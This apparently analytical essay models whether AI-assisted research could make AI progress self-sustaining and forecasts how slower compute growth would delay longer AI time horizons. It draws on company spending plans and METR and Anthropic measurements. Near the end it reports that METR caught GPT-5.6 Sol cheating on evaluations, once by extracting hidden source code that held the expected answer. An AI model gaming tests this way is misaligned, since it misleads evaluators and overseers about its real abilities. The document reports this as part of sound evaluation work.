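AI systems may speed up algorithmic progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each take half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that process's compute to zero, A would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI will probably be much better at some parts of the work than at others.

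### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so p is the proportional gain in research effort per index point. If the return to research is 1 and q is 6.5, the condition becomes p > 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

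Their estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is log 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. S is then 0.56, so the loop isn't self-sustaining.

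A loop of this strength would still matter a great deal if compute stopped growing. In the earlier example of a ten-year compute freeze with β at 1, A rose 15-fold, but with S at 0.56 it would rise about 88-fold.

### How far off could the calibration be?

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is one of the most disputed numbers in the field.

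The value of q is probably too high, because the regression used to estimate it counts some gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, capability rose only about 60% as steeply with compute as it did across all models. Using this shallower slope would lower q to about 4. The calibration also assumes that capability responds equally to better algorithms and to more training compute, which is false if some algorithms help only in large runs.

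The table shows the gain in research effort per index point that would make the loop self-sustaining.

| Return to research | Threshold if q is 6.5 | Threshold if q is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 7% | 12% |

The weakest input is p, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence. The fourfold gain is the median answer from a March 2026 poll, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which 130 research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with their output using no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The calculation also pairs answers about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would put p at only 2–4%.

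Even an accurate figure for staff output would overstate p, because labour is only one input to research. If labour's weight is 0.33, as in the previous section, a fourfold gain in output per researcher raises research effort 1.6-fold. That is 3% per index point, far below every threshold in the table.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If staff output had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four points would be worth 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think p is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

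They also suggest calculating p from spending. If a company buys its research inputs cost-effectively, p equals the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by an exponent for the value of better models relative to more copies. Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates imply an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 on the index scale. A company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach a p of 15%. But the exponent combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and no company publishes the spending share. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

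### Is AI already doing the research?

AI labour, the input missing from the calibration, is certainly growing. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and growth this fast can't continue for long. But the increase is large enough to affect the calibration. If AI labour made up even 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold in half a year, it would add about 0.46 to the annual growth rate of research effort, which is 1.1 in the calibration.

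More AI labour doesn't guarantee proportionally more research. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

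Anthropic's staff also rate how independently AI carries out different kinds of research work. The share of this work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). This measure is closer to what the model needs, although the tasks AI can complete may not have been the ones holding research back.

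AI systems do best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model made several improvements to inference efficiency autonomously. Such improvements can add a second feedback loop, because they let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In an extension of their model, Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can push progress past the threshold even when the first loop is too weak.

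METR's results suggest that the second loop is weak at present. METR gave agents a harder task of the same kind, speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors had already optimized. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 in labour for each 1% of speedup. Anthropic's 52-fold figure is probably so high because its starting code still contained many easy gains.

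There is other evidence against a large effect so far. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-5.6 system card that no model in that family reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result is stronger evidence that the models have improved than that they match people.

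### After full automation

Chan and colleagues consider the case where AI systems do all the research. If better software increases the effective number of AI researchers in proportion to A, then pq equals 1 and the feedback condition reduces to λ/β > 1. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and a return (λ/β) of about 1.4.

With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the pace implied by *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

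This calculation leaves out experimental compute. The subfield estimates count authors, who also had more compute each year, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the return look higher than it would be with compute fixed. If the number of authors is a proxy for all research input, including compute, the return to labour alone is about 0.9 when labour's weight in that input is 0.67, and about 0.5 when its weight is 0.33. In either case, progress would slow even after full automation.

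The number of AI researchers could become so large that small differences in how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute matter. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times lower or higher. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million without adding experimental compute, and the two inputs had equal weight, its research effort would rise 100-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 1, 15-fold with 0.83, and only twofold with 0.5.

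Chan and colleagues judge that current productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Chan and colleagues also list obstacles other than compute, including tasks that remain hard to automate and training runs that can last three months or more.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

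The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A implies that enough copies of a weak system could do anything a strong one could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

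In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same inference compute over more and more tasks. For both efficiency and capability, the ratio of the rate of improvement to the growth of research input must exceed 1.

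Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 per year and growth in research staff at 0.86, so the first ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he infers from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He counts only the part of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms, a little under half by Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, and gets a ratio of 3.45. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of cases.

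The capability ratio is less reliable than it appears because METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent researchers' everyday work. The efficiency ratio is so close to 1 that the choice of inputs could determine whether it is above or below 1. Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out experimental compute, the opposite simplification to the one Whitfill and colleagues make. If experimental compute counted for half of research input and grew 3.3-fold a year, the efficiency ratio would fall to 0.9.

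### When the compute-only law is still good enough

Feedback doesn't by itself break the proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth. Suppose training, experimental and inference compute all grow at rate g, and let w be the combined weight of the last two in research effort. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that staff numbers are constant. Effective compute AC grows at rate g_A + g, so research effort grows at wg + pq(g_A + g). On a balanced path, multiplying this by λ/β gives g_A. Solving for g_A and substituting it into the equation for horizon growth gives

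g_Y = γ · [1 + (λ/β)w] / (1 − S) · g

The compute-only law is the case where w is 1 and S is 0. If S is constant and below 1, halving compute growth still halves horizon growth, and a forecaster who uses the recent ratio of the two will get the right answer without modelling AI labour.

The formula also shows that AI can speed up progress considerably without making it self-sustaining. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies that AI made capability grow roughly 1.6 times as fast, and an increase in S from zero to 0.4 would eventually be enough to produce that speedup. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model, in which more compute speeds up progress without changing whether gains amplify themselves. The slope of a capability trend therefore can't show which side of the threshold a company is on.

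A changing S is a bigger problem for forecasts. If S rises from zero to 0.5 while compute growth halves, horizon growth ends up at its original rate, but a forecast using the old ratio would predict half that rate. If S reaches 1, the formula no longer applies because there is no balanced path.

The compute-only law would be most accurate if experiments were a strict bottleneck. More capable AI would then add almost nothing to research effort, and p and S would both be close to zero. A company might still get a burst of progress until its AI systems had done all they could without more experiments. The law already covers one kind of feedback, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more compute, provided that the forecast of compute growth includes this effect.

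Even above the threshold, the law wouldn't fail immediately, because an improvement has to be built into a new model before it can help develop the next one. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how fast gains can amplify, however much compute a company adds. If the loop strength were 1.2, a small extra gain in capability could grow by at most 44% a year with a six-month development cycle, or at most triple each year with a two-month cycle.

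## How much would slower compute growth delay longer time horizons?

The growth model converts any forecast of research compute into a forecast of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use the rule

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

The ratio in brackets is the constant c. The estimate of c is close to 1 and uses only OpenAI, which has the best data on both trends. At that ratio, if research compute only doubles in a year, the time horizon also doubles, so its doubling time rises from seven months to twelve.

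### The forecast of November 2025

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which the press had reported that September. They assumed that spending would then keep growing indefinitely at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep rising as fast as it had from 2018 to 2025. On this path, research compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

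Under the rule, AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, but only two years for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

Longer tasks are delayed more because more doublings of the horizon remain when the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months and has reached 16 hours at 50% reliability and 4 hours at 80%. If compute growth then falls to a third of its old rate, each doubling takes 21 months, so each remaining doubling adds 14 months of delay.

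| Task length | Doublings left at 50% | Delay | Doublings left at 80% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0 | none | 2 | 28 months |
| 64 hours | 2 | 28 months | 4 | 56 months |
| 256 hours | 4 | 56 months | 6 | 84 months |

The 80% horizon starts lower, so it reaches any given length later, and more of its growth happens while compute is growing slowly.

This simple version gives delays of 1.8, 4.2 and 6.9 years, close to the published forecast of two, four and seven. It assumes that the horizon starts at o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and that compute growth falls to a third of its previous rate in a single step at the start of 2027. In the actual projection, compute growth declines more gradually.

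### If returns to compute decline

Whitfill and colleagues also ran the forecast with their alternative curve, in which the compute elasticity falls as training compute rises. They re-estimated the return to research so that the model still matched the growth in horizons up to 2025. The delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

The delay grows because each doubling of the horizon now requires more compute than the last. Suppose research compute doubles every seven months for 28 months, and every 21 months after that. If each doubling of the horizon takes one doubling of compute, the fourth arrives just as the slowdown begins, with no delay. If each takes 20% more doublings of compute than the one before, the first four take about 5.4 doublings of compute instead of four. The last 1.4 happen after the slowdown begins and take 29 months instead of ten, so the fourth doubling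 of the horizon arrives 19 months late.

For this reason, Whitfill and colleagues call their main results a lower bound on the delay if returns are declining and an upper bound if returns are rising. The seven-year figure looks too pessimistic because such a strong bend is hard to reconcile with the faster growth in horizons since 2024. But even a slight bend would lengthen the delays.

### What OpenAI's new plans do to growth

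OpenAI's reported spending plans rose during 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters in February that the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports that the projection had risen to about $750 billion by July because of new agreements with cloud providers. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure" while the $600 billion covers only compute, so part of the increase may come from a change of definition.

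The forecasting rule depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI spends 43% more than under the old plan in every year from 2026 on, compute jumps once and then grows at the same rate as under that plan. With a ratio of 1, the horizon is 43% longer from then on, which is about half a doubling. That brings a milestone forward by less than four months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by 11 months if it doubles every 21.

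The totals also imply an average growth rate. OpenAI probably spent around $18 billion on compute in 2025, since the projected $9 billion for research was about half of its compute spending. If spending grows by the same factor every year, a five-year total of $600 billion requires 1.7-fold annual growth, and $856 billion requires 1.9-fold. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, compute grows 2.2-fold a year under the smaller plan and 2.4-fold under the larger one. Both rates are slower than the 3.3-fold annual growth from 2018 to 2025.

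The true starting point may be higher, which would make the implied growth even slower. OpenAI's R&D spending, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power, received $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount.

These averages include compute for serving customers, and they don't show when the slowdown would happen. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives part of the plan for research: $32 billion on training in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027, and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030* gives $121 billion for 2028, slightly more for 2029 and less than $100 billion for 2030 (the text has "million", evidently a slip). The two reports are consistent, since subtracting the 2026–2028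 figures from the total leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030. The table uses that remainder to estimate those two years, assuming a ratio of 1 and a 30% annual gain in operations per dollar.

| Year | Research compute spending | Growth in compute | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $32 billion | about 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
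| 2028 | $121 billion | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
| 2029 | about $123 billion | 1.3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2030 | about $99 billion | about 1.05-fold | more than 10 years |

Most of the slowdown comes after 2028. The table also shows a weakness in the original method, which extends the final projected year's growth rate indefinitely. If applied to this plan, the method would predict that the time horizon almost stops growing after 2030, because of one number in a company's long-range budget.

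That number is not very reliable. OpenAI plans the cut for 2030, the year it told investors it would stop losing cash, so the cut may reflect a financial target more than a technical limit. OpenAI has also repeatedly raised its spending plans for a given year as that year approached. The Decoder (2025) reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026, and within about half a year the figure had risen to $32 billion.

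Its forecasts of cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, changed even more. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion that autumn and $25 billion in early 2026. By December it was on course for $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In all of the first three forecasts, OpenAI expected to generate around $40 billion of cash in 2030. Because OpenAI kept raising its near-term forecasts while hardly changing the one for 2030, a plan to slow down several years from now is only weak evidence that the slowdown will happen.

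### Why compute growth might slow anyway

Long construction times are a reason to expect compute growth to slow, whatever OpenAI plans. Whitfill and colleagues cite an article on this by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A company can rent spare chips within weeks, but a large new data centre takes a year or more to build, and power plants and chip factories often take longer. The more compute a company wants, the earlier it has to order. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a company that orders one year ahead must commit to 3.3 times its present compute. If it orders three years ahead, it must commit to 36 times its present compute before it knows whether its next models will earn the money back.

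Electricity sets a clearer limit. If OpenAI's data-centre capacity kept tripling every year, it would grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the whole United States. According to The Business Times, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of commitments to develop 30 gigawatts at a cost of $1.4 trillion. Even if OpenAI had all 30 by the end of 2030, its capacity would have grown only 1.7-fold a year, about half the recent growth rate. Compute would grow somewhat faster than capacity, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

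A memory shortage could slow compute growth by making AI chips more expensive, which would undermine the forecast's assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which only a few manufacturers make, and new factories take years to build. If a company doubles its spending while chips become 30% more cost-effective, its compute grows 2.6-fold. If cost-effectiveness stops improving, its compute only doubles, which lowers the growth rate by more than a quarter.

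Finance may become a constraint sooner. OpenAI expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $1,118 billion in spending, including $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Investors have to cover the $278 billion difference. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but by its own projections this money could run out in 2028. It has also postponed its stock market listing.

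Higher revenue forecasts have improved the outlook since then. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from the $62 billion it forecast at the start of 2026. It now expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 instead of $57 billion, even though it burned far more than planned in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has claimed that a lack of computing power was holding back sales. If she is right, some of the additional compute will pay for itself.

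AI companies' compute can also grow faster than the world's supply of chips, because they still use a minority of it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equivalent to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a worldwide total equivalent to about 16 million. This could postpone a slowdown in their compute growth, but only briefly. If the world's stock doubled each year while these three companies' compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, their share would rise from a quarter to the entire stock in less than three years.

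METR's autumn study of Anthropic is the best evidence that no slowdown is imminent. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but that it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi takes the finding as a sign that nothing clearly stands in the way of further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also covers only the period to late 2027, before most of the slowdown in OpenAI's plan.

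A slowdown by 2030 therefore seems likely, mainly because tripling compute every year would soon require implausible amounts of power and money. Its timing is much less certain, but the evidence from 2026 points to a later start than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

### The forecast's record so far

The forecast has been too low for the best models. It starts from o3 and doubles the horizon every seven months, which gives just under five hours for February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, a level the forecast doesn't reach until around November. But METR's confidence interval is wide and starts at 5 hours, so the forecast falls just below it.

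Higher spending can't explain much of this error. OpenAI's 2026 training budget was about 70% larger than the company had expected the previous autumn, which in the model adds about five months of horizon growth at the old pace. But most of that budget was still unspent in February, and Opus 4.6 was made by Anthropic, not OpenAI.

OpenAI's models would be a fairer test, since the forecast used OpenAI's data. In June, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts such runs as successes, the horizon partly measures skill at exploiting the test, but if it counts them as failures, it may underestimate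 the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly.

Even the original forecast may have been too optimistic when judged by performance on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolated trend. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests tend to leave out.

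The data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give AI systems harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the objection affects how to interpret a forecast date, because a system with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to do a month of ordinary research.

None of this tests the central claim, because the forecast and the old trend are almost identical in the forecast's first year. Time horizons can show whether the model was right about a slowdown only after compute growth has clearly fallen.

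### Rerunning the rule with the recent trend

The table uses the simple version of the forecast to show how much the newer data matter. It gives the date at which AI systems reach a one-month horizon (167 hours), with the delay caused by the slowdown in brackets. The first row approximates the published forecast. The others start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assume either that horizons go back to doubling every seven months or that they keep doubling every 4.5 months, as they have recently. In every row, compute growth later falls to a third of its old rate and horizon growth falls in proportion.

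| Starting point | Doubling time before the slowdown | Start of slowdown | One month at 50% | One month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7 months | 2027 | 2033 (4.2 years) | 2037 (6.9 years) |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 months | 2027 | late 2030 (2.6 years) | 2035 (5.3 years) |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 months | 2029 | 2028 (none) | early 2031 (1.3 years) |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.5 months | 2027 | mid-2028 (1 year) | early 2031 (2.8 years) |
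| Opus 4.6 | 4.5 months | 2029 | mid-2027 (none) | mid-2028 (none) |

The updated rows all give a different date from the published 2033 for one-month tasks at 50% reliability. A faster trend shortens the delay because fewer doublings remain when the slowdown begins, and the slowdown adds less time to each. It adds 14 months to each remaining doubling when the doubling time is seven months, but only nine when it is 4.5 months.

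When the slowdown starts matters just as much. If compute growth holds up until 2029, as OpenAI's early-2026 plan roughly implies, then at either pace AI systems reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability before the slowdown, which instead delays longer tasks. With a 4.5-month doubling time, a one-year horizon (about 2,000 hours) at 80% reliability would still arrive about a year and a half late.

These dates are sensitive to the single measurement they start from. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was five hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time since the first GPT-4 was about 5.5 months. One-month tasks at 50% reliability would then arrive in mid-2028 without a slowdown, and nearly three years later, in early 2031, with a slowdown in 2027. The dates also assume that the higher ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is permanent. If part of the recent growth doesn't depend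 on compute, a slowdown would cause a shorter delay than the table shows.

As long as horizon growth depends on compute growth, a slowdown delays long tasks more than short ones and reliable performance more than occasional success. For example, an employer who needs an AI system to finish a month's work 80% of the time would face a longer delay than one who can check the results and accept failure 50% of the time. This pattern of delays is more robust than the projected dates.
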